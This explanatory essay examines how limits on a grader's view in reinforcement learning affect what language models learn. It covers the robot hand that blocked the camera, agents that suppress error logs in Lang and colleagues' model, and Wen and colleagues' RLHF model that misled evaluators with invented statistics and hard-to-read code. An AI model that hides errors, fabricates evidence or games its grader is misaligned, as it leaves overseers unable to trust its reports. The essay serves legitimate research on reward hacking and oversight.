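# How limits on what a grader can take in shape what AI training rewards

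## What a grader sees and how its score trains a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Later training shapes how it answers questions, solves problems and uses tools. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a short program. The model being trained is called the policy.

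Graders can take in only a limited amount of material. A person rating a simulated robot may watch a two-second clip, and a model rating a long report may receive only the first few thousand words. Training then applies the score to the whole work, although the grader saw only part of it.

### From score to behaviour

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the training loop. The policy receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes one or more answers. The grader gives each answer a number. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model that determine what it writes), and the changed policy writes new answers. A training run can repeat this loop over thousands or millions of batches.

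The update has a simple core:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(output | prompt)

Here θ denotes the parameters and π the probability that the policy gives to an output. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. Ψ measures how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

Many methods set Ψ to the advantage, which measures how far an output's score is above or below the average. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one problem and a program scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5. If all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

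In the basic version of the method, the policy gets one score per output, with no indication of which passage earned it. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short words and parts of words that models read and write, so the same score multiplies the update for every token. If the grader saw only part of the output, training still makes the unseen text more or less likely along with the rest. For example, if a grader reads only page one of a report and gives it a high score, training also reinforces whatever is on page nine.

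### People, models and programs as graders

Human raters can judge things nobody has managed to write as a formula, such as whether a backflip looks right, but they are slow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents for simulated robots and Atari games by showing contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips and asking which was better. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, yet people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

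The rest of the scoring fell to a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the human choices and then scores new outputs without anyone watching. Reward models for text usually rest on the same assumption about preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the model's score and σ squeezes the difference into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The usual design, according to Lambert, computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token of the text. If software has cut the text short, the last token is simply wherever the cut fell.

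An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions to score an output or compare two. A developer can use one without first collecting human preferences, but has to assemble its prompt, and so decides, sometimes without much thought, what the judge reads.

Programmatic checks run code against tests or compare a final answer with a known one. They take little compute and give consistent results, but they cover only what their author specified. A typical maths checker extracts the final answer and does not check the reasoning above it.

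One policy can train on several of these at once. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with task-specific verifiers where answers could be checked, and elsewhere with a reasoning model that estimates how likely a response is to win a comparison.

### The grader's view and how it falls short

The grader's view is the part of the task material and the output that reaches the grader. It can fall short in four ways, and all four can occur in a single training run.

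The simplest limit is truncation, which means cutting a text at a fixed length and discarding the rest. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), LLM judges scored 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work from transcripts trimmed at 12,000 characters. The median transcript, at 11,797 characters, fit within the limit, but 57 of the 120 did not. Even with full transcripts, the judges did worse than the benchmark's own scoring on two of three measures, so truncation was not their only weakness.

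Sometimes the grader is never sent the material. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason about images, includes a judge prompt stating that the conversation involves an image "not shown to you". The judge instead compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. That may be adequate for a short factual question, but the judge would find it hard to catch a false remark about a part of the image that the reference does not mention.

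Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how misleading such a gap can be. A judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply from 400 runs of a simulated support desk, some with a deliberately inserted fault. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the faultless versions of those runs, which gave it exactly the same text, just as often, so its flags did not reflect even partial detection.

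A grader's view can also be limited on purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action. It gave the judge only the prediction, without the reasoning before it, so that self-praise in the reasoning could not raise the score.

Developers also sample, shrink or summarise what they pass on. An image may be reduced to a fraction of its resolution, or a video to a handful of frames. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that receives the same kind of log as a training grader but uses it to estimate whether an AI agent is about to fail. The monitor gets at most three recent steps, and each action is cut to 700 characters and each observation to 900. If the result is still too long, software removes text from the middle. Short excerpts may also be hard for human graders to judge. Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the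 first level of the Atari game Qbert with real human feedback, and they suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to evaluate.

The remaining shortfall is the least visible, because everything fits in the grader's input and the grader still does not use it. Mohammadi's judge was tested on faults that left the reply unchanged, and its score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of matching clean runs it flagged. When the judge received every step of a run but was told to assess only the reply, it scored +0.69. Changing only the instructions, so that they told it to check each step, raised the score to +1.00, the maximum.

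Limits on input length also affect how reward models are trained. TRL's *Reward Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, gives a default maximum of 1,024 tokens, and the tool drops any comparison in which either text is longer. A reward model trained with those settings may still accept a 5,000-token text, even though its training data included none that long.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

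"The length limit" can mean the most the policy may read, the most it may write, or the most the grader may read. verl's *Config Explanation*, the manual for an open-source reinforcement learning library, lists these as separate settings: `max_prompt_length`, `max_response_length` and the reward model's own `max_length`. The sample configuration allows 512 tokens each for prompt and response and leaves the reward model's setting empty. A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, is a separate limit. The policy's window has to hold the prompt and response together, while an LLM judge's has to hold the task, the output and the judging instructions.

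If the prompt is too long for the policy, verl stops with an error by default. The user can instead have verl cut the prompt on the left, on the right or in the middle, but the policy then works on an incomplete task. A poor answer may then have nothing to do with the grader.

The limit on writing can stop learning altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target, and capped each attempt at 256 tokens. Every attempt hit the cap before finishing and failed the check, so the model did not improve. The reward and the algorithm were not at fault. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts ran over, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls this condition "accuracy-reward starvation". If every candidate answer hits the cap before its conclusion,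 all of them score zero and correctness cannot rank them.

An LLM judge may penalize unfinished work less than a program does. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) studied an AI dental hygiene coach, using five judges to score answers that included 35 cut off by the generator's limit. All five marked the cut answers down for instruction following, but one, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated them slightly higher for completeness than the finished answers (0.807 against 0.781). The cut answers were not a random sample, so the small gap means little, but a sensible completeness score should have been lower for them.

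The limit on the grader's input is harder to notice. Suppose a team raises the policy's output limit from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 but forgets that the grader's input is cut off at 4,000. The second half of an 8,000-token answer then has no effect on its score. Nothing looks cut off in the training log, because the policy finishes its answers. The grader still returns ordinary scores, and the reward curve may well go up.

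### The robot hand

In the best-known early example of a policy exploiting a limited view, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that from the camera's angle it only appeared to be grasping it. The original account is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray that announced the work with human raters, not in the research paper.

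The training loop is enough to explain this behavior, without any intention to deceive. The agent began with random movements. Raters compared video clips that gave little sense of depth, so a hand in front of the object could look as if it were grasping it. The reward model was trained to predict the raters' choices, and the policy was trained to increase the reward it predicted. Blocking the camera's view of the object was probably also easier to learn than grasping it, since the hand can do that from many positions without closing on anything.

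DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate how inaccurate human feedback can mislead a reward model. That is fair, but it slightly misplaces the fault, because the raters seem to have judged the picture reasonably and the picture lacked the depth cues they needed. OpenAI's remedy fits this reading. The team kept the raters and drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and OpenAI reported that this addressed the problem. The post doesn't include a count of how often the behaviour appeared or success rates before and after the change, so the case shows that training can produce such a policy but not how often it does.

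### When a limited view changes what the policy learns

A gap in a grader's view misdirects training only if the resulting errors are related to the policy's behaviour. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. If the average error is the same whatever the policy writes, it cancels out over many samples, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so pushing them all up by the same amount changes nothing. The errors make training slower and less steady but don't change its direction. If the average error is higher for some outputs than for others, the update favours those outputs, and more training makes the problem worse.

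A grader that reads only a tenth of each output misses most of the mistakes, whether it reads a random tenth or always the first. But a policy can gain by having its mistakes in the part the grader doesn't see only if that part is predictable, as it was with the robot's fixed camera.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) build a general hypothesis on this kind of gap. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They argue that graders compress a rich goal into a simple number, partly because their context windows are restricted, so quite different behaviours receive the same score. Strong optimisation then drifts towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. The hypothesis is more a way of organising known cases than a proof, and it does not predict which gaps a given policy will find.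 The formal theory of partial observation is meant to be more exact.

Evidence from limits on how much a model can write suggests that the same rule for cut-off answers can help or hurt training. *PAEC* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, capped answers at 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of them early in training. The paper warns that this may create "implicit selection pressure" against long answers, which is separate from length bias, where a grader reads the whole text and scores it by its length. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a maths and coding model, compared penalising cut-off answers with leaving them out of the update. At short limits, it found that penalties added noise and that leaving the answers out worked better. In the last stage of maths training, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the penalty worked better, by 1.2 to 2.9 points on the four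 scores reported at that length. A likely reason is that a short limit cuts off many sound solutions along with the rambling ones, while at 32,000 tokens an unfinished answer has more often gone wrong.

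## Predicting what training does to the parts a grader cannot see

A deterministic grader gives identical inputs the same score. If two reports share their first 4,000 tokens and the grader reads only those, both get the same score, even if one ends in careful analysis and the other in nonsense. If the grader is partly random, the scores might differ, but the difference would be unrelated to the endings.

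Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory on this fact. Mahran sorts all possible inputs into cells of inputs that a grader cannot tell apart, and proves that anything the grader computes must be the same for every input in a cell. In one example, a judge marks maths solutions that have valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty kinds of solution. If the judge reads only the final answer, there are ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed kind of solution. A longer rubric doesn't help the judge tell the two apart if it still covers only the final answer.

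The theory covers what an evaluation can certify, but not training. A policy isn't penalized for putting rubbish where the grader can't look, but the mathematics of the update predicts a milder outcome, at least at first, than the policy filling those parts with it.

### The update for text after the cut

Suppose the grader reads the first k tokens of an output and ignores the rest. The score is then a function r(y₁…y_k), where y_t is the token in position t. Written out token by token, the basic update is the average, over the outputs the policy samples, of

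r(y₁…y_k) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t)

where y_<t is everything before position t, including the prompt. Now take a token after the cut. By the time the policy writes it, the first k tokens already exist and the score can no longer change, so r is just a constant. What remains is the average of ∇ log π over the tokens the policy might write next:

Σ π(y_t | y_<t) · ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t) = Σ ∇π(y_t | y_<t) = ∇1 = 0

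The sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one, which is also why a constant grading error cancels out. The expected update from each token after the cut is therefore zero.

As noted earlier, a high score for page one also reinforces page nine in any single sample, but these effects cancel across samples. Suppose the policy writes a careful ending 90% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time, and every output has an advantage of +1. Each careful ending pushes the log-odds of care up by 0.1, and each careless ending pushes them down by 0.9. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, because the many small pushes from common endings balance the few large pushes from rare ones. The effects still cancel if training subtracts the average score of a group of outputs or divides by the spread of the group's scores, because both depend only on text the grader saw.

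Training can still change the unseen text indirectly. The same parameters produce both parts, so a policy that learns to check its arithmetic on page one will probably also check it on page nine. It could also learn to put all its good work at the start and let the quality drop later. Since later text continues from earlier text, a different opening leads to a different ending even if the policy would still continue any given opening in the same way. The derivation doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

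A penalty for leaving the starting model acts on the unseen text directly. Many training runs subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The policy that maximises the score minus this penalty has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y₁…y_k) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model. The exponential factor depends only on the first k tokens, so π* continues any given opening exactly as π₀ would. In theory, then, the penalty keeps training from changing how the model writes the unseen text after a given opening. Best-of-N selection, which samples N outputs and keeps the one the grader scores highest, has the same property without any training. Best-of-N can still improve the unseen text, because careful openings tend to come with careful endings.

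Noise can also change the text the grader doesn't see. An update that is zero on average isn't zero in every batch, so without a penalty the unseen text follows a random walk. The steps get smaller as one kind of ending comes to dominate, so the policy can develop a habit and keep it for a long time. Two runs that differ only in their random seed could end up with different habits in the unseen text.

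### What breaks the cancellation

The argument holds only if the score is final before the unseen text begins. A length bonus or a rule that the output must end properly breaks that condition. The grader still reads only the first k tokens, but later tokens now affect the score because they determine the output's length and ending. Training shapes those tokens to satisfy the rule, and a length bonus rewards padding as much as analysis of the same length.

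Dividing the loss by output length has a similar effect and is easier to miss. Some training code averages the update over the tokens of each output instead of summing it. An output with advantage A and length n then contributes (A/n) · ∇ log π(y), the same update that a score of A/n would produce without the averaging. With an advantage of +0.5, each token's update is weighted by 0.0005 in a 1,000-token output and by 0.000125 in a 4,000-token output, so the shorter output is reinforced more strongly. With an advantage of −0.5, the longer output is penalized less. The policy learns to stop early after openings that usually score well and to ramble after openings that usually score badly, even though the grader doesn't score length. Dividing every output's update by the same constant avoids this.

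A smaller complication is that many libraries reuse a batch for several updates and cap how far each token's probability can move, which is called clipping. Clipping removes some of the pushes and leaves others, so they no longer cancel exactly. Strictly, the result holds only for the first update on fresh samples.

The order of the parts matters most. If the grader sees only the end of an output, or only the state of a computer after an agent has finished with it, the hidden part comes first and affects what the grader sees. Training then shapes the hidden part for its effect on the visible part. For example, it can reward an agent for suppressing an error message early on, because that leaves a cleaner log.

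### When care is limited

Even when the unseen part comes at the end, the gradient result doesn't account for tradeoffs between parts of the work. A policy with a cap on its output or reasoning has to divide that limited amount among the parts, so care put into one may be unavailable for another.

Suppose a report has two halves and the policy has 10 units of care to split between them, a on the first half and b on the second. The true quality is √a + √b, so each extra unit on either half helps less than the one before. The grader reads only the first half and gives a score of √a.

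An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47, the best possible quality. Putting all 10 units into the first half gives the highest score but lowers the quality to √10 = 3.16, a loss of 29%. Most of that loss comes from the last unit moved. Moving one unit away from the even split raises the score by 0.21 and lowers the true quality by only 0.02, while moving the last unit raises the score by 0.16 and lowers the quality by 0.84. A developer who compares full reports early in training could easily see nothing wrong.

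This is compatible with the zero update for later tokens. The pressure acts on tokens before the cut, including any reasoning in which the policy plans the report, and the second half gets worse because less of the budget is left for it. This argument predicts no loss if the policy's budget is large enough to do both halves well. It also predicts no loss if the grader reads one half chosen at random, since the expected score is then half the true quality.

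### What the grader assumes about the missing part

People who see part of a piece of work usually guess about the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this guess at the centre of a formal model of training from human comparisons. The policy produces a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), the total reward it deserves. The grader sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and holds beliefs B about which sequences could have produced it. The return as the grader believes it to be is

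G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

When the grader compares two runs, its chance of preferring one depends on their believed returns, through the same σ rule that reward models use. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary training recovers G_obs up to a constant if comparisons are unlimited and the states fully determine the observations. Training therefore selects the policy with the highest average believed return, J_obs, although the developer wanted the one with the highest average true return, J.

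A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's runs, the two are tied together by simple bookkeeping:

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The paper's main example is a software installation. An agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. A working CUDA adds 10 points and a failed attempt costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as never having tried. The grader would take off one extra point for a hidden failure. The table applies the formulas from the paper's appendix to two graders. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, one grader puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50% and the other puts it at 90%.

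| After installing the driver, the policy | True return (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Believed return | True return (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With the less suspicious grader, hiding errors has the highest believed return, so training selects it over the honest attempt. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the policy has both a higher overestimation error and a higher believed return than a reference policy. The definition doesn't require intent.

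With the very suspicious grader, the agent's best choice is to stop, since CUDA will probably fail. But stopping looks to the grader like a hidden failure. Training instead selects an open attempt that fails nine times out of ten, because the grader can see from the log that the agent concealed nothing. This is overjustification, where a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

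Their central theorem is that if training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal one. The selected policy has a higher believed return and a lower true return, so the gap between the two is larger than for an optimal policy. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The theorem classifies the failure when training selects a bad policy, but it doesn't predict whether training will select one or how bad it would be.

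The thresholds in the examples are more useful for prediction. Let r be the extra penalty for a hidden failure, and let suspicion be the grader's confidence that silence means concealment. If an honest attempt is worth making, hiding wins whenever suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for r = 1 and 50% for r = 5. When CUDA's chance of working is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best choice, but training won't select it at any level of suspicion.

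Making the grader more suspicious doesn't always help either. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library that installs silently when all goes well. If the grader trusts that silence means success, the policy learns to skip NumPy. If the grader is sceptical, the policy learns to produce long logs that the grader would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success and a one-point penalty for the long log, the policy switches between these behaviours when the grader's trust is at 30%.

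Lang and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated grader in these same small worlds. They fitted a reward function to the grader's exact choice probabilities and computed the best policy for it. The CUDA results matched the predicted threshold in every setting, and the NumPy results matched in all but four. These results confirm the algebra, but only tests on trained models can show how often language models behave this way.

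### What better knowledge can recover

Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J in the special case where the grader knows exactly how the policy behaves, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly about both. Individual runs can still get the wrong score, but the errors cancel out, so the grader would be right on average even without reading the log. In the CUDA example, a grader who knew that the policy always hides errors would read every silent log as a failure, and hiding would then be worth 3, its true value.

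Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and the case is weaker than it seems even if they hold. Suppose a grader knows that the second half of the policy's reports is usually careless and lowers every score to match. The average score is now correct, but a report with a careful second half gets the same reduced score as the others, so the policy still gains nothing directly from writing one. The policy also changes at every update, so the grader's beliefs have to change with it. A reward model trained once on last month's outputs still reflects how the policy behaved then.

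One could instead keep the imperfect grader and correct for its guessing afterwards. Lang and colleagues prove that if the training software knows the grader's beliefs B exactly, the grader's comparisons determine the true return up to a constant and an "ambiguity". Two return functions differ by an ambiguity if both could come from rewards on individual states and their difference averages to zero under the grader's beliefs for every possible observation. In symbols, the difference lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns rewards on states into returns. No amount of further feedback of the same kind can distinguish two such functions.

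The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two versions' values. A learner could give the error-hiding version a very large reward, lower the other's to compensate, and still fit every comparison perfectly. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the values of other runs determine the uncertain one. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred return.

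Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four settings where ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy. It found the best policy in three of them. In one of those three, their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck.

This kind of correction cannot close every gap. In another of their examples, there are three actions, a, b and c, and c is the best. Actions b and c usually look identical to the grader, but c occasionally produces the outcome of a instead. If the grader prefers the shared appearance of b and c, training selects b, which produces that appearance every time. If the grader prefers a, training selects a, so no rule for choosing between the two appearances leads training to c.

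### Qualities the score leaves out

The limit can apply to what a score covers as well as to which pages a grader reads. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited.

They first prove that if the machine settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. As in the two-halves example, if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could trade a little of it for more of a scored one. They point out that the minimum may be tolerable.

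A second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. A converse theorem shows that without the first condition, there is some incomplete score that a machine can raise as far as possible while the world keeps returning to an acceptable state.

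Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even allocation gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system scored only on revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss is bounded because a very negative value uses up as much of the 100 as a very positive one, so no attribute can fall without limit.

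So for a given grader, it matters how bad the unseen part can get. A blank second half of a report is useless, but an agent with access to someone's files can do serious harm in a step the grader doesn't see.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, gains in the score are real gains. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a rough version of this, though it keeps the wording of the unseen text, not necessarily its quality, close to what the starting model would write. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) described the results as interesting but recorded doubts about how well they apply to current real-world settings. Those doubts seem fair, particularly because the paper's model assumes a machine that optimises its score completely, while training runs stop before that point.

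Economists had studied the same problem in people's pay thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, take the example of teachers paid by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, and critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression to concentrate on them. If the tests are perfectly accurate but cover only basic skills, the best rate of pay for test results works out as

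α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. If both tasks are worth 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the ratio is 1, the best rate is zero. If the ratio is −0.5, because practice at one task makes the other easier, the best rate is 1.5, which is more than the measured task is worth.

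The sign of C₁₂ is also the central question for AI training, and the gradient derivation left it open. A policy that learns to verify facts may do so everywhere, including where the grader doesn't look, but one that learns to use most of its tokens on page one has fewer left for page nine. We can't tell from the economics or the gradient which effect is stronger in a given run, so somebody has to measure it.

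Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract can be one with no incentive pay. In their model of a home-remodelling contractor, punctuality is measurable but workmanship isn't, and the job is worthless without workmanship. The best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk, provided the contractor would do some decent work without a bonus. Similarly, if a starting model already takes care over the half of the work the grader can't see, and if care really is limited, training hard on a score for the visible half can be worse than not training on that score.

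They suggest changing the job as well as the pay, by giving measurable tasks to one worker and unmeasurable ones to another. A developer could similarly train separate models for the parts of a task that a grader can and cannot check, although the model for the parts it cannot check would need another source of training.

### The claim that hacking is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this economics to AI and draw a much stronger conclusion. They argue that any optimised AI agent will neglect the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method, and that reward hacking is therefore structural rather than a fixable bug.

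In their model the policy divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, of which the grader measures K. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far behaviour follows the grader as opposed to what the developer actually wants. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is the grader's weight on it, the policy acts as if the importance were

λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

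Unmeasured qualities keep the smallest share of their true importance, so they get too little effort. In the two-halves example, with r and w both 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy puts 8 units into the first half and 2 into the second, for a quality of 4.24. Raising λ to 0.9 lowers the quality to 3.46. The model helps show how even partial commitment to the real goal reduces the loss of quality.

Neglect is inevitable in this model mostly because of its assumptions. The model assumes that effort on one quality never helps another, which excludes cases where skills carry over. Wang and Huang acknowledge that correlated qualities would weaken the effect, but assert without proof that some neglect would remain. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, which allows for tasks that help each other, neglect is not guaranteed.

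A more serious problem is that the model counts the numbers a grader returns rather than the qualities those numbers reflect. Wang and Huang treat a grader that returns a single number as measuring one quality, and conclude that a single overall score leaves almost everything uncontrolled. But if the grader reads both halves of the report and returns √a + √b, maximising that single number gives the even split with no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the score responds to everything important in the right proportions, which the number of outputs doesn't determine.

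They also argue that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. With T tools, about T²/2 pairs can interact, and if each interaction needs its own check, a budget that grows more slowly than T² covers a shrinking share of them. The arithmetic is right, but a test that runs the whole task and checks the result can cover many interactions at once. The last step also assumes that distortion rises as coverage falls. They haven't proved this, and it is false when the grader measures nothing, because every quality then keeps the same share of its importance and the model predicts no distortion.

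Wang and Huang's most practical proposal is an index that a developer could compute before deployment by dividing a quality's effective importance by its true importance. Even when effort is equally productive on every quality, a measured quality with an index above 1 can get too little effort, although Wang and Huang state that it gets too much. For example, if three equally important qualities have the same square-root returns and indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, the second should get 3.33 out of 10 units of effort but gets 1.16, because the first gets most of them. In such a case, the ranking of qualities by index is still informative, but an index above 1 doesn't show that a quality gets too much effort.

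Whether hacking is inevitable also depends on how it is defined. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems from Skalse and colleagues (2022). They call a score hackable if some change from one policy to another within a given set raises the score and lowers the true reward. Moving one unit of care from the second half of the report to the first is such a change. If the set of policies is large enough to contain a continuous range in every direction, every score is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. For a finite set of policies, apart from a degenerate case, some unhackable score always exists that isn't merely a copy of the true reward, but a developer may not be able to find it. And in the continuous case, training may not make a harmful change even if one exists.

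*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that fits practice better. The score must correlate with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable only if maximising it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference. Hacking is avoidable under this definition, and the paper proves that its repaired reward function prevents it.

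These definitions can classify the same training differently, as the two-halves report shows. Suppose the starting model puts only one unit of care into each half, for a quality of 2. Training on the first half alone makes the model use all 10 available units, but only on that half, for a quality of 3.16. Wang and Huang would count this as distortion, since a quality of 4.47 was possible. By Laidlaw's definition, with the starting model as the reference, it isn't hacking, since the reports got better. If the starting model had already split 10 units evenly, the same training would count as hacking under both definitions. So the claim that hacking is inevitable holds for the strictest definitions, under assumptions that already contain much of the conclusion. For someone deciding whether to use a particular grader, the comparison with the starting model is probably more useful.

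### When a second grader helps

A common response to a weak grader is to add another. It follows from Mahran's cells that this lets the graders distinguish more inputs if and only if the new one separates a pair that all the existing ones confuse. In the maths example, adding an observer that reads only the reasoning splits each of the judge's ten cells, so the two together can distinguish all twenty kinds of solution. Running the first judge five times and averaging may reduce noise, but the judge still can't tell a flawed solution with the right answer from a valid one. Similarly, three different language models that all receive the same cut report can't distinguish reports that differ only in the missing parts.

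The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Mahran's cells are exact, while real graders distinguish things with varying reliability. A grader can also fail to use a difference that is present in its input, as Mohammadi's judge sometimes did.

The condition still takes little work to apply before training starts. A developer can write pairs of outputs that differ only in something important, such as whether the conclusion on page nine is sound or invented, and compare the exact inputs each grader would receive. If every grader gets identical inputs for both outputs in a pair, the scores cannot favour the sound conclusion over the invented one.

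## Checking what actually reaches the grader

Comparing the inputs a grader would receive for two outputs only helps if the grader actually receives those inputs, and developers often don't know whether it does. The policy's output usually goes through a template, a length limit and a tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens) before it reaches the grader. A mistake in any of them can remove material without raising an error.

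A developer can check for this before training starts, using outputs from the starting model:

1. Save the exact input the grader received.
2. List every field that the software cut, dropped or summarised.
3. Put a marker at the end of each field and count how often it survives.
4. Ask whether a competent reader could reach the right verdict from what remains.

One example is a well-known experiment on misleading language models. Other researchers later read its code and found that the policy and the reward model had both received much less input than most readers of the paper would have assumed.

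### The experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model better at its task or only better at convincing people. RLHF usually applies this feedback through a reward model.

Wen and colleagues' main task was reading comprehension, using the QuALITY dataset, which pairs stories of about 5,000 tokens with questions about them. For each question, they kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a version of Meta's small Llama 2 model, had to choose an answer and argue for it in writing. They trained it once with a reward model built from human verdicts on this kind of argument, and once with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies.

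The second task was programming. A solution counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. A pilot study showed that people checking such programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests each, so the training score depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This score imitated human graders fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of one person and another.

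Wen and colleagues then ran 150 hours of human evaluation. They hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story on screen. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training score | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
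|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in how often it was wrong. The evaluators hadn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

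The evaluators' comments show some of what changed with training. The trained model invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. One incorrect program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed evaluators towards testing the code instead of reading it.

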